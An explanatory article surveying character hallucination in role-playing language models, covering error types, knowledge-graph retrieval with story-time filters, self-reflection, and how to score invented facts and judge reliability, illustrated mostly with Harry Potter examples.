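# Knowledge graphs and self-reflection as remedies for character hallucination in role-playing models

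## What character hallucination is and what the two remedies try to do

A role-playing model is a language model instructed or trained to answer as a particular character. *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, lists emotional companions, video-game characters and digital clones of real people among the uses. The source work, which is the novel, series, script or biography the character comes from, determines what is true of the character. Character hallucination means an answer that contradicts the source work or shows knowledge the character does not have. Two common remedies leave the model itself unchanged. Developers can turn the source work into a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, and give the model the relevant facts before it answers. They can also use self-reflection, in which the model criticises its own draft and rewrites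 it.

Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *TimeChara*, a benchmark of interview questions for fictional characters, put the question "Who is your wife?" to Harry Potter in his first year at Hogwarts. A model that answers "Ginny Weasley" has made a mistake. (The slip they illustrate comes from a fifth-year Harry, who mentions the marriage years before it happens.)

A language model ordinarily hallucinates when it states something false, but a role-playing model can also hallucinate by stating something true that its character would not know. Harry Potter does marry Ginny, for example, but an eleven-year-old Harry would not know that. In *Staying In Character*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this error "Factual Overreach". Their example is Inspector Lestrade, who should not confirm Sherlock Holmes's correct deduction at Baker Street about a commissionaire's background, because Lestrade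 was not there.

An accurate answer can still be wrong for the role if the character wouldn't know it. The correct reply is then often a puzzled "I don't know" in the character's own manner. What the character knows depends on the time point, the moment in the story at which the model plays the character. The knowledge boundary separates what the character knows at that moment from what they don't, and questions about anything beyond it are out-of-scope.

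### Kinds of error

Published transcripts and test questions show at least five ways to go wrong.

- The model invents an event. Sadeq, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play*, asked Hagrid, the Hogwarts gamekeeper, for his fondest memory of Harry and his friends. The reply recalled them all "flying on Norbert's back". Norbert is a baby dragon, and nobody in the story rides him.
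- The character knows something from another era or another fictional world. GPT-3.5, playing Isaac Newton for Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors*, denied that Marie Curie was a scientist of his time and then showed that it knew about her work in chemistry anyway.
- The character knows its own future. Sadeq and colleagues asked Harry, minutes after the Sorting Hat had placed him in a house, what a strange look from Professor Snape meant. The reply brought up a prophecy, Snape's remorse and his "final actions".
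- The character claims to have been at a scene it missed. "Did you see the moment when Harry received the Invisibility Cloak on Christmas?" is a question that Ahn and colleagues put to two first-year pupils. Ron was there and should say yes. Hermione was not, so a Hermione who describes the moment is wrong even if she gets every detail right.
- The character accepts a false premise. Asked "How did you become Slytherin?", first-year Harry should reply that he is in Gryffindor.

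These kinds of hallucination can overlap. Sadeq and colleagues asked a model playing Gobber, the blacksmith in *How to Train Your Dragon*, to describe his wedding to Queen Elsa, who is from a different film. The model accepted the false premise and the character from another fictional world, and invented a first meeting on a chilly day and a grand ceremony with dragons overhead.

To test whether role-playing models catch errors about their characters, Zhang and colleagues took 495 true memories of nine well-known figures and made two false versions of each. One contained a small error that the character could correct, and the other contained something beyond the character's knowledge. None of the 21 models they tested in role got more than 65% right, and accuracy was about 15% lower on the errors the character could correct. They attribute this gap partly to how closely a slightly wrong memory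 resembles the right one.

### Two causes

Some errors come from missing detail. A model has absorbed much more about Harry Potter than about his classmate Padma Patil, so it fills the gaps in what it knows about her with something plausible. Sadeq and colleagues found that factual precision fell from the most popular characters of *How to Train Your Dragon* to the least popular. *RoleRAG* (Wang, Leung and Shen, 2025) reports a similar pattern for GPT-4o-mini and minor Harry Potter characters, mostly on questions about specific experiences. *Dynamic Context Adaptation for Consistent Role-Playing Agents with Retrieval-Augmented Generations* (2025) tested three models on 15 characters without any outside material and found that none could play them effectively.

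Other errors have the opposite cause. The model learned a fact in training and fails to withhold it when playing a character who wouldn't know it. The clearest recent evidence comes from *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on 40 real and fictional characters from five regions. It first asked, yes or no, whether the character knew of some person or thing outside its era or story. In a separate run, it asked a concrete question about the same person or thing, with five possible answers, one of which was to decline. GPT-5.5 correctly denied the knowledge 86.9% of the time but declined the concrete question only 45.2% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash did better on both, at 94.0% and 64.4%. The older GPT-4o denied the knowledge 91.3% of the time but declined the concrete question only 18.9% of the time.

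To check whether those answers were lucky guesses, Han and colleagues had each model play the person the question was about. GPT-5.5 had denied knowledge and then picked the true fact 519 times. In 510 of those cases, it also answered correctly when playing that person, so it was not guessing. The format may inflate the failure rate somewhat, because it lists the true answer among the options and a free conversation does not.

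The two causes seem to affect different characters, with invention more likely for obscure ones and leaks more likely for famous ones. Han and colleagues found the gap between denying and declining widest for Spanish and English-speaking characters (58.5% and 50.2% of cases) and narrowest for Indonesian and Korean ones (both just under 40%). They guess that well-learned knowledge is harder for a model to suppress. With eight characters per region, this evidence is only suggestive.

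Simply cutting off trained-in knowledge would be a bad cure, because many of the correct details come from there too. When Sadeq and colleagues hid the names in their prompts, so that GPT-3.5 could make less use of what it remembered, the share of supported facts in its answers to trick questions fell from 0.72 to 0.56. (A prompt is all the text a model receives before it answers: instructions, character description, question and any other material.)

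Facts in the prompt can also leak into a character's replies. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) describes a game character who speaks no Spanish and overhears two mechanics say, in Spanish, that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. A companion asks what they said, and the character tells him. To separate leaks from guesses, Zhang wrote two versions of each scene that differed only in the secret, then measured how much more often replies named the secret from their own version than the one from the other version. Across 11 models with downloadable weights, the difference was 67 percentage points for speech the character could not understand and 72 for speech it could not hear. When asked out of character, most of those models correctly reported what the character could perceive.

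The best current models are far better at this. In Zhang's main tests, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at or below 1 point and Claude Opus 5.5 at or below 5.4, though Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 26 to 36 at a low reasoning setting. But a model with a low score can do worse when the prompt changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from zero to 21 points after changes to the prompt's layout and wording, even though the secret was just as inaccessible as before. Any attempt to fix role-play by adding facts to the prompt has to account for this sensitivity.

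### The first fix was training

Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) coined the term "character hallucination" in *Character-LLM* and proposed a remedy. They trained a separate copy of a small model, LLaMA 7B, for each of nine characters, including Beethoven, Cleopatra and Voldemort. Each copy was trained on one to two thousand scenes that GPT-3.5 wrote from encyclopedia profiles. Fewer than 100 of these were "protective scenes", in which someone keeps pressing the character about things it cannot know and the character responds with bewilderment.

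In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, the Beethoven model without protective scenes answered when asked how to write a quicksort, a standard sorting program, in Python. The model with those scenes said it did not understand and asked for an explanation. Shao and colleagues also report that the scenes did not harm the rest of the performance. This evidence is thin by later standards because it rests on selected cases and ratings by GPT-3.5. When Ahn and colleagues went through the 1,307 test questions, they found only 57 about things in the character's future, all from a different era or story. It is harder for a model playing first-year Harry to be ignorant of the Battle of Hogwarts than for one playing Beethoven to be ignorant of Python, because everything around the battle belongs to Harry's world.

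The problem persisted despite the fix. In *Concept Incongruence*, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four general-purpose models play 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993, and asked them about US presidents who held office before and after each figure's death. The models answered every question correctly when they were not playing a role. When they were, they should have declined every question about the period after the figure's death, but Llama 3.1 8B declined only 18.7% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 9.6%, while Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4.1 nano hardly ever did. Some responses that began as refusals still gave the answer. For example, a model playing Marie Curie first said she didn't know who the 46th president was, then said she had asked her husband and "he told me it's Joe Biden."

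Refusals by Llama and Claude rose gradually over the decades after the person's death, with no sharp change at the year of death itself. To find out why, Bai and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from Llama's internal activations whether the person was dead. It was almost always right when the prompt just asked for information about the person, but only about 85% of the time when Llama was playing them.

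The result has two caveats. The prompt told the model to "only output the answer", which does little to encourage refusals, and the paper notes that some users may want a Marilyn Monroe who can discuss current politics. None of the four models had been trained on protective scenes for these figures, so the study does not test that training directly, but it does show that general-purpose models had not picked up the habit of declining by 2025. A stricter prompt, which gave the year of death and told the model to compare dates, raised Llama's refusals of questions about events after the character's death by 75.5 points. It also lowered the model's accuracy on the questions it did answer by a further 6.5 points.

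### What a graph and a second look are for

Training a model for every character is expensive, which is one reason researchers turned to methods that work on any model. The simplest is text retrieval. *In-depth Analysis of Graph-based RAG in a Unified Framework* (2025) describes a program that splits the source text into chunks, finds those most relevant to the question and puts them in the prompt. It usually finds them with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. Passages on similar subjects have similar lists, so a computer can measure how close they are.

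A knowledge graph stores facts instead of passages. Its nodes represent entities such as people, places and objects, and its edges represent the relations between them. These relations can be semantic, temporal or causal, according to *Integrating Graphs, Large Language Models, and Agents* (2026). Each fact is a triple made up of a subject, a relation and an object. The five triples below describe the Invisibility Cloak scene.

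| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Harry | receives | Invisibility Cloak |
| Invisibility Cloak | first appears in | Christmas scene |
| Christmas scene | falls in | Harry's first year |
| Ron | is present at | Christmas scene |
| Hermione | is absent from | Christmas scene |

Suppose a user asks a model playing Hermione whether she saw Harry get the Cloak. Graph retrieval starts at the node for the Cloak, follows the edge to the Christmas scene and finds the edge that records her absence. The model can use that record to answer no. Text retrieval would probably fetch the passage in which Harry unwraps the Cloak, which may not mention that Hermione is absent.

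The graph mainly supplies missing detail. Whether it also helps keep a character within its knowledge boundary depends on what its builders include and what they allow the model to retrieve. *Living the Novel* (2025) describes a graph of *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Sea* that ties its contents to story time, so that a character cannot spoil the ending. Retrieval without such a filter can make a character less likely to refuse questions it shouldn't be able to answer. On Tang and colleagues' questions about eight novels, ordinary text retrieval raised accuracy on facts the character could know from 36.4% to 63.8%, but cut correct refusals from 38.2% to 10.0%.

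Self-reflection works on the answer instead. The model writes a draft, looks for faults in it and writes a new version, sometimes several times over. For first-year Harry the steps might be:

1. Draft: "My wife is Ginny Weasley."
2. Critique: Harry is eleven at this point, and the marriage is still years away.
3. Rewrite: "My wife? I'm eleven!"

Self-reflection is mainly a remedy for cases where a model reveals knowledge from its training that the character shouldn't have. There is some reason to expect it to work, since Han and colleagues found that models can usually identify the limits of a character's knowledge when asked directly, and a critique step can include that question. It is less likely to help when the model lacks details about the character. If the model never learned what Padma Patil did at the Yule Ball, it has nothing to check its draft against, so it may accept an invented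 account of the evening or replace it with another invented one.

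## Measuring invented facts in a character's answers

A developer has to score answers with and without a fix to find out whether it removes invented facts or only replaces them with new ones. Researchers do this in four main ways, and each misses some errors.

### Four kinds of score

The loosest measure is a rating. A model judge, which is a language model that scores another model's answers, reads the character profile, the conversation and the reply, then rates the reply from 1 to 10. *Memory-Driven Role-Playing* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2026) uses eight such ratings, including one for avoiding forbidden answers such as plot spoilers and one for sounding natural. A rating can cover anything in the judge's instructions, but a 7 doesn't show which fact was wrong, or whether any was. If a fix raises the average from 7.1 to 7.6, the answers may contain fewer invented facts or may just read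 better.

A yes-or-no judgement against a labelled answer is narrower. *TimeChara* judges replies against labels, as do Zhang and colleagues, who planted one error in each of their questions. They gave the judge the character's reply and an explanation of the error, and the judge decided whether the reply had corrected the error or, where the matter lay beyond the character's knowledge, had expressed doubt or refused. Because GPT-4o had helped to write the questions, they used DeepSeek-V2 as the judge to avoid a bias towards GPT-4o's own output. The results are easy to interpret, but they cover only the planted error. If a model playing Newton corrects that error and then describes a dinner with Galileo that never happened, the reply still passes.

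Factual precision covers everything in the answer. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, developed it for biographies written by language models. They split each text into short statements with one piece of information each, because a single sentence often mixes true and false (40% of ChatGPT's sentences did). They then checked each statement against Wikipedia and calculated:

factual precision = supported statements ÷ all statements

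The shares of supported facts that Sadeq and colleagues reported for Hogwarts characters are scores of this kind.

The fourth method is an automatic entailment check. A classifier receives a passage from the source and a sentence from the answer, and estimates whether the passage implies the sentence, contradicts it or does neither. This takes little enough computation to run on every reply, but it works poorly on dialogue. For example, "She gave me a right telling-off" can't be checked without first identifying "she" and "me". Surface cues may also affect the scores. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) describes a way to test any checker for this by appending a phrase that adds no facts, such as "The summary entails information in the document", and seeing whether the score rises.

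Precision and entailment both work poorly for role-play because characters constantly say things the source neither supports nor contradicts. If Hagrid mentions that he has had a long day, the formula lowers his score. Min and colleagues chose biographies partly to avoid such cases. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) separates contradicted statements from unsupported ones and reports that the unsupported ones were the largest group for every model and dataset tested. Counting only contradictions would be too lenient, though, because it would miss inventions such as Hagrid flying on Norbert's back, which nothing in the books contradicts. Someone has to decide which unsupported statements are claims about the story and which are small talk.

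The result also depends on which text the answers are checked against. If a model playing first-year Harry says "My wife is Ginny Weasley", a check against all seven Harry Potter books counts the statement as supported. Checking only against the chapters up to that point in the story solves this. It does not catch a model playing Hermione that accurately describes a scene she missed, so questions about scenes the character did not witness need labelled answers.

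### Precision rewards saying less

Suppose a user asks Hagrid how he came to raise a dragon. One version of the model produces an answer with ten statements, of which the book supports seven, so it scores 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7. Another produces only "I'm gamekeeper at Hogwarts", which scores 1 ÷ 1 = 1.0 even though it tells the user nothing about the dragon.

One remedy is to measure recall as well. Jafari and colleagues list the facts that a good answer should contain and count how many the answer covers. If the list for Hagrid's dragon has ten facts and each of the seven supported statements covers one, the long answer has a recall of 0.7. The short answer has a recall of only 0.1, even if his job is on the list. The usual way to combine precision and recall is their harmonic mean, F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.7 for the long answer and 0.18 for the short one.

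But a character in a casual conversation doesn't need to state ten facts. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) more simply reports the number of supported statements beside precision. Hagrid's two answers would then score seven supported statements at 0.7 precision and one at 1.0. The paper doesn't use the common shortcut of dividing by a fixed expected number of facts, because that number may be wrong for a given question and can push recall above 1.

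Making more claims doesn't guarantee a better answer either. On one set of general-knowledge prompts, Jafari and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1 claims for every fact on the list, while GPT-4o-mini made 5.2. Gemini's recall was slightly higher (44.4% against 42.6%), but its precision was ten percentage points lower (28.6% against 38.6%).

Refusals also complicate precision, because a pure refusal contains no factual statements and its precision is therefore undefined. *FActScore* excludes refusals from the average. ChatGPT declined to write 14.2% of the biographies, while InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, declined only 0.5%, and Min and colleagues presume that declining helped ChatGPT's score. This exclusion is awkward for role-play because the average gives a character no credit for declining questions it should decline.

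These effects can make a fix look better than it is. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) retested five training methods with reported accuracy gains. When compared on the same tests, they showed almost no significant improvement over the untrained model. One method's released model declined most of the questions on a short-answer test, which automatically raised its score because the metric excluded refusals. Removing claims that were true but irrelevant to the prompt lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every method that answered at length. *Core* (2024) warns that a model could also inflate its score by repeating whatever is most likely to be true.

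In Amatya and colleagues' experiments, changing either the evidence source or the judge affected the results more than any of the five methods did. A precision of 0.8 in one paper is therefore hard to compare with 0.8 in another. Within a single comparison, precision is informative only when reported with the number of supported statements and the refusal rate.

### How reliable model judges are

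*PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can tell who is speaking, a more basic skill than judging a performance. Each model saw a two-turn exchange from a novel, script or video. The first speaker was named, and the model had to identify the second from usually four candidates, each with a profile. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly 68.8% of the time, and most scored 40 to 60%. Twenty university students averaged 90.8%. In one exchange, Harry wonders why Ron doesn't understand him, and someone tells Harry he is getting obsessed with Malfoy. A later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Hermione a 75% chance of being the speaker and Ron, the right answer, 10%, because the tone seemed too measured for Ron.

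The gap is real, but its size is hard to estimate because the models and the students were tested on different hard samples. Zhou and colleagues tested the models only on exchanges where another model, Qwen-max, had put no more than 50% confidence in the right answer, so models would presumably do better on ordinary dialogue. The students answered questions that DeepSeek-R1 had got confidently wrong. Naming a speaker is also a different task from spotting an invented fact with the book to hand. Still, models with extra role-play training did worse than the general models they came from, while reasoning models did better, which is useful to know when choosing a judge.

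Those models date from 2025, and later studies have compared judges with people in other ways. In *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025) showed judges two replies to the same conversation and checked whether they preferred the one human annotators had preferred. Guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4o agreed with the annotators on 69.1% of pairs, GPT-5 on 67.6% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 65.2%. A small model that Ding and colleagues trained on human rankings of role-play replies reached 88.3%, but only 80.3% on staying consistent with the role.

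Two 2026 studies report more encouraging results for model judges. In *From Facts to Insights*, GPT-5.1's scores for 200 role-play answers correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two human annotators, whose own scores correlated at 0.88 with each other. In *EvolvingWorld*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the majority of three people on 90 to 100% of comparisons, depending on the aspect of character. Its comparisons covered longer stretches of play, where differences may be easier to see than between two versions of one reply.

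Good agreement on average can hide inflated scores. In *Memory-Driven Role-Playing*, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4.1-mini's scores with a bilingual annotator's on 800 items. In English, the model averaged 9.54 for coherence and the annotator 8.06. For fidelity to a character whose name had been disguised, the averages were 9.10 and 7.62. Correlations ranged from 0.53 to 0.88. The lowest was for how well English replies handled out-of-scope questions, the score that matters most for character hallucination. The two averages there were nearly equal (7.10 and 6.98), so comparing averages alone would have missed the low correlation.

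Wang and colleagues corrected the scores by fitting a straight line from the judge's marks to the annotator's. On those out-of-scope questions, the gap between the best and worst combinations of small model and prompt shrank from 3.25 points to 0.90. The only annotator had also helped write the scoring rules, so the corrected scale partly reflects one person's taste.

Rankings vary less between judges than absolute scores do, at least when the differences are large. *MemRole* (2026) used three models to judge the same answers. Claude Opus 4.6's answers got 72.5 from GPT-5.5, 72.0 from Claude Opus 4.6 and 79.4 from DeepSeek V3.2. All three judges put the larger MemRole model more than 11 points ahead of HER-RL, a rival role-playing model. The smaller MemRole model trailed HER-RL by 0.1 points with GPT-5.5 as judge and led it by 0.7 and 1.8 with the others. A gain of about a point from a new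 graph or critique step could easily depend on the judge.

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) models a judge without the right answer as having to solve the question before it can grade. If that is right, a judge that lacks details about a minor character will have as much trouble catching invented facts as a model reviewing its own draft. Giving the judge a reference helps a great deal. In *RAVEL* (2026), which tested judges on writing tasks and not on role-play, a high-quality reference improved agreement with people more than any other part of the set-up.

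The reference given to the judge can bias the scores. When *PHASE-Tree* (2026) changed only the character description that the judge saw, the character scores for the same answers shifted. *From Memory to Behavior* (2026) found that scores agreed less well with human judgement when the references came from material the role-playing model had already seen, because such references tended to reward surface matching. A developer who tests a knowledge graph should therefore give the judge passages from the book rather than the graph entries that went into the prompt.

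*Emotion-Aware and Context-Grounded Dialogue Agents for Personalized Video Game Interactions* (2026) warns that judges tend to prefer longer and more enthusiastic replies and to bunch their scores near the top. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) found no advantage for longer answers with GPT-5 as the judge, though it tested simulated customer complaints rather than role-play. Retrieval and critique can both change the length of a reply, so it helps to check whether scores rise with word count.

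### A minimal test set

Ordinary conversation is a poor test because it may never touch on the facts being tested. *TRACE Bench* (2026) checked existing free-chat transcripts against lists of what each character profile required and found that the transcripts covered only 73.74% of the key points. A judge with a fixed scoring sheet still has to score the points that never came up. *CharacterBench* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using questions that target one feature at a time, such as asking a character from 17th-century England whether he is familiar with computers.

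A developer can do the same with five groups of questions. The examples below are for a Harry Potter who has just had his first Christmas at Hogwarts.

| Group | Example | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts | Who took you shopping in Diagon Alley? | Hagrid |
| Obscure facts | What did Hagrid give you for Christmas? | A wooden flute |
| Out-of-scope matters | What's the safest way into Mordor? | Puzzlement, with no details of Mordor |
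| The character's future | Who did you take to the Yule Ball? | He knows of no such ball |
| False premises | Why did you turn down a place on the Quidditch team? | He accepted it and plays Seeker |

Obscure facts should be scored as a separate group because averages over famous material hide the worst failures. In Min and colleagues' 2023 tests, ChatGPT's factual precision fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects became rarer.

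Each question should have a labelled answer and the passage that supports it, so that a judge from a different model family can mark the reply yes or no. For the first two groups, a refusal fails, and the results should include precision and the number of supported statements alongside the pass rate. For out-of-scope and future questions, a refusal passes only if the rest of the reply reveals nothing about the answer. For questions with a false premise, "I don't know" is not enough, because the character should know that the premise is wrong, as Harry would know that he is on the team.

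The five scores should be kept separate. A model that refuses everything gets 0% on three groups and 100% on two, for an average of 40%. A model that answers every factual question correctly, but never declines and accepts every premise, also averages 40%, so a fix that turned one into the other would not change the average.

With 100 questions in a group, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so detecting small gains requires more questions. Someone who knows the book should also mark a sample from each group by hand, without knowing which version of the model wrote which answer.

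Voice, meaning the character's manner of speaking, attitudes and personality, needs a separate score, preferably from readers who compare pairs of replies. In Wang and colleagues' tests, scores for coherent, natural replies were only weakly correlated with scores for staying within the character's knowledge (0.11 in English and 0.14 in Chinese).

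## Building a knowledge graph from the source work

A knowledge graph can supply only the details extracted from the book. Extracting them by hand from a whole novel is slow, so builders have a language model read the text in pieces and record the people and facts it finds. A program then combines these records into one graph. RoleRAG, a system published by Wang and colleagues in May 2025, follows this pattern closely.

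### From text to entries

RoleRAG builds its graph from novels and encyclopedia pages from Wikipedia and Baidu Baike. It splits the text into chunks of 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Each chunk repeats the last 100 tokens of the one before, so a sentence cut off in one chunk usually appears whole in the next. A book of 100,000 tokens gives about 200 chunks.

GPT-4o mini reads each chunk on its own and fills in two kinds of record. For Harry's first Christmas at Hogwarts they might look like this:

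| Record | Fields |
|---|---|
| Entity | Name: Hagrid. Type: character. Description: gamekeeper at Hogwarts. |
| Relation | Source: Hagrid. Target: Harry. Description: gives him a wooden flute for Christmas. Strength: strong. |

Relations have free-text descriptions instead of the short labels used in triples, such as "receives". The descriptions keep more detail but make it harder for a program to detect contradictions between relations. Finally, the program stores a 3,072-number embedding of each entity's name and description.

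This procedure doesn't check the records against the text. *Beyond Linear Context* (2026), which builds graphs of long novels with a small local model, adds such a check. The model has to copy out the passages that carry the plot, and a program confirms that each copy appears in the book. Every relation then needs a quotation to support it. For one novel, the program rejected 164 quotations and 91 relations. The method leaves out literary description and "filler dialogue", which makes sense for questions about plot, but in role-play a character's voice often comes through in that dialogue.

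### Joining the names of one character

Because the model reads every chunk separately, it may record Anakin Skywalker in one, Darth Vader in another and Lord Vader in a third. If the three stay apart, a search for one misses what the book says about the others. Database researchers call the repair entity resolution, and *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) divides it into three steps: narrow down the candidates, match pairs, and combine the matches into groups. RoleRAG's alias merging does the same:

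1. Take the next entity. If it is already in the database, skip it.
2. Fetch the k entities in the database with the most similar embeddings, then add the new one.
3. Show a language model the names and descriptions of each pair and ask whether they are the same person. If the model answers yes, link them.
4. After the last entity, treat every connected group (all the entities that a chain of links joins) as one person.
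5. Ask the model to choose one name for each group.

Step 2 makes this affordable. Suppose a series yields 5,000 entities. Comparing every pair would take 5,000 × 4,999 ÷ 2 comparisons, or about 12.5 million. With k = 10, each new entity meets at most ten others, so the total is at most 50,000, which is 250 times fewer. (Wang and colleagues put the saving at the number of entities divided by k, which would be 500 here, but that counts each pair in both directions.)

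The program then builds a table that maps every old name to the chosen one and uses it to replace the old names throughout the graph. If several records now describe the same person or relation, the model condenses their descriptions into one.

The results read like encyclopedia prose and can be vague. In an example Wang and colleagues give from their Beethoven graph, the entry for Mozart mentions his "influencing Johann" without identifying Johann. Beethoven's father and one of his brothers both had that name.

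### How one wrong verdict spreads

Wang and colleagues report better answers with merging than without it. They don't count wrong merges, but the algorithm shows how these could happen.

The Harry Potter books have two Tom Riddles. One is a rich Muggle (a person without magic), and the other is his son, who becomes Lord Voldemort and murders him. Suppose the model correctly links "Lord Voldemort" to "Tom Riddle, Head Boy at Hogwarts", then wrongly links "Tom Riddle, the squire's son" to the Head Boy. All three names now refer to one person, even though the model never compared the squire's son with Voldemort. The last step then condenses the lives of father and son into one description.

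This can happen even with a low error rate. If the model wrongly linked one pair in a thousand, 50,000 comparisons would produce about 50 false links, and each could merge two biographies.

A correct verdict might not keep the two Tom Riddles separate either. The mapping table maps names to names, so both men end up under one heading unless it also records which Tom Riddle a passage is about. The check in step 1 carries the same risk if it compares only names.

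The opposite mistake splits one character in two. Scabbers, the pet rat of Harry's friend Ron, is really the wizard Peter Pettigrew, but a description of an old rat has little in common with a description of a wizard. If neither description is among the other's ten nearest neighbours, the model is never asked whether they refer to the same character. Chains of links can help, because a later entry such as "Pettigrew, who lived for years as Ron's rat" resembles both and may connect them. This is the main argument for grouping by chains despite the danger.

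*Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026) tests this danger on business records. Three listings for "Sakura Sushi" formed a chain, and the program merged a restaurant in Portland with one in Seattle without ever comparing the two. Grouping by chains did no harm on a small, clean set of restaurants, but it did very badly on data where the matching step had made many false matches. The paper proposes building small groups first, then comparing every pair of groups before joining them, and blocking the merge if there is a single piece of contrary evidence. For the Riddles, the fact that one of them is a Muggle would be enough to block the merge.

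False merges also happen in graphs built from novels. In *NS-ST-GraphRAG*, Lin (2026) built a graph of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, a Chinese classic with 120 chapters and about 400 named characters, one of whom is called Fengjie, Sister Feng and the Second Mistress Lian. Lin's program merged entities whose names or aliases overlapped, without using a model, and reduced 1,105 entities to 774. Forms of address such as "aunt" and "second master" caused it to merge different people, including four minor characters with a fifth. Lin stopped the program from using such terms as evidence, but an expert still found five wrongly merged groups, one of which combined three princely titles, and 21 conflicts over which character an alias belonged to. Lin did not measure an overall rate of merging errors.

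Lin's original design would have refused to merge two names with conflicting positions in the family tree, but the finished program lacks this safeguard. It would have kept the two Riddles separate, because one is the other's father. *Beyond Linear Context* has a simpler rule and merges two names only if a quotation from the book supports the merge.

### Putting time into the graph

RoleRAG's records have no field for time. When the model condenses everything about Harry Potter into one description, details from when he was eleven and from when he was married end up in the same paragraph, and a developer can't easily separate them.

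*Living the Novel*, from December 2025, adds time information while building the graph. A language model extracts characters, places and relations from the novel, then plot events and background such as geography and technology. Every entity, relation and event links to a node that represents a moment in the story. The user picks a moment on a slider, and the program searches the graph and discards any results dated later before the character answers.

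To test this, the researchers asked characters from *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Sea* 100 questions about events that happen after an early point in the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the answers and passed those in which the character showed no knowledge of the event. The full system had an average pass rate of 90.8%, compared with 87.2% for a version without the separate training in each character's personality. The versions without a time filter, and GPT-4o with only a character prompt, scored between 26.8% and 42.2%.

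The filter alone may not explain this large difference. The same stage of the project also trains the model to refuse questions about the future, using example conversations generated from the graph. The paper describes the 87.2% version as relying on prompts for its characters, and it isn't clear whether that version also skipped the refusal training. GPT-4o was tested without the time-filtered graph, so the test doesn't show how much the filter would help a stronger model that has memorized more of the book.

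The filter controls only what the program retrieves. The full system still failed on roughly one answer in ten, perhaps because the model remembered the novel from training or because some entries had the wrong date. It did worse on questions from outside the story, such as a request for Python code, passing 73.5% of them. The version without personality training passed 60.5%.

Other tests suggest that the graph and the training work best together. On a five-point benchmark of role-playing quality, the full system averaged 4.22, compared with 3.61 without personality training and 3.58 with that training but no time filter. A plain model with ordinary text retrieval averaged 3.13, and GPT-4o scored 3.47. Fifteen people who knew the novel ranked the full system first in 48 of 62 comparisons. All the formal tests used this one book, which tells its story mostly in order.

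Facts that a story keeps secret are harder to date. Scabbers has been Pettigrew since before Harry started school, so a filter based on when things happen would let a first-year Ron retrieve that fact. Dating it to the chapter that reveals it would hide it from Ron, but would also leave Pettigrew, in that same year, unaware that he is a wizard. Merging aliases can also reveal the secret, because it puts both names on one node. A safer graph would store "Scabbers is Pettigrew" as a separate relation and record when each character learns it.

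Chapter numbers are also too coarse for some books. In *Dream of the Red Chamber*, the Imperial Consort's visit runs across chapters 17 and 18, while other chapters cover several days. Lin therefore extracted 1,989 events and also recorded their order within each chapter. An expert confirmed 12 of them as landmarks for interpreting words like "before" and "after". In a single example from development, the program had to find who asked for a divination after a jade went missing. With the time filter, it found the right scene in chapter 95, but without the filter it returned an unrelated earlier scene.

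### A graph for one character

RoleRAG and *Living the Novel* build one graph for a whole cast, whereas *DREAM* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a separate graph for each character and organises it by events. A language model reads the book chapter by chapter and checks whether each chapter contains a complete event in the character's life. If the event is unfinished, the program adds the next chapter and the model checks again. This avoids cutting a scene in half, which can happen when the text is split into fixed chunks.

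The model describes each event at two levels. The broad level covers the setting, the character's role and appearance, and typical dialogue. The finer level breaks the event into small plot steps and records what the character felt, believed and did in each. Relations such as "motivated by" connect an action to the feeling or belief behind it, and "cognition update to" connects an old belief to the one that replaces it. A "cognition update to" link could in principle record Ron learning the truth about his rat. The prompts forbid "he" and "she" in the records so that each one makes sense outside its chapter. Each character needs a separate graph, which has on average 32 events and 4,087 nodes, or about 128 per event.

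Xiao and colleagues compared DREAM with several other methods on conversations based on 100 books. The strongest of these used a detailed character profile that stays the same throughout the story. GPT-4o judged the results, and the table shows average scores out of 100.

| Model | Fixed profile | DREAM | DREAM without timestamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.4 | 62.9 | 58.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9 | 59.4 | 57.0 |
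| Qwen 2.5 72B | 58.1 | 59.8 | 58.2 |
| CoSER-8B | 56.8 | 58.1 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 | 57.2 | 55.0 |
| CharacterGLM-6B | 52.4 | 53.8 | 53.2 |

DREAM beat the fixed profile by 1.2 to 4.0 points. Timestamps account for much of the gain, and without them GPT-4o and Gemini did slightly worse than with the fixed profile. The scores cover storyline and character in general, so they don't directly measure how often a character revealed future events.

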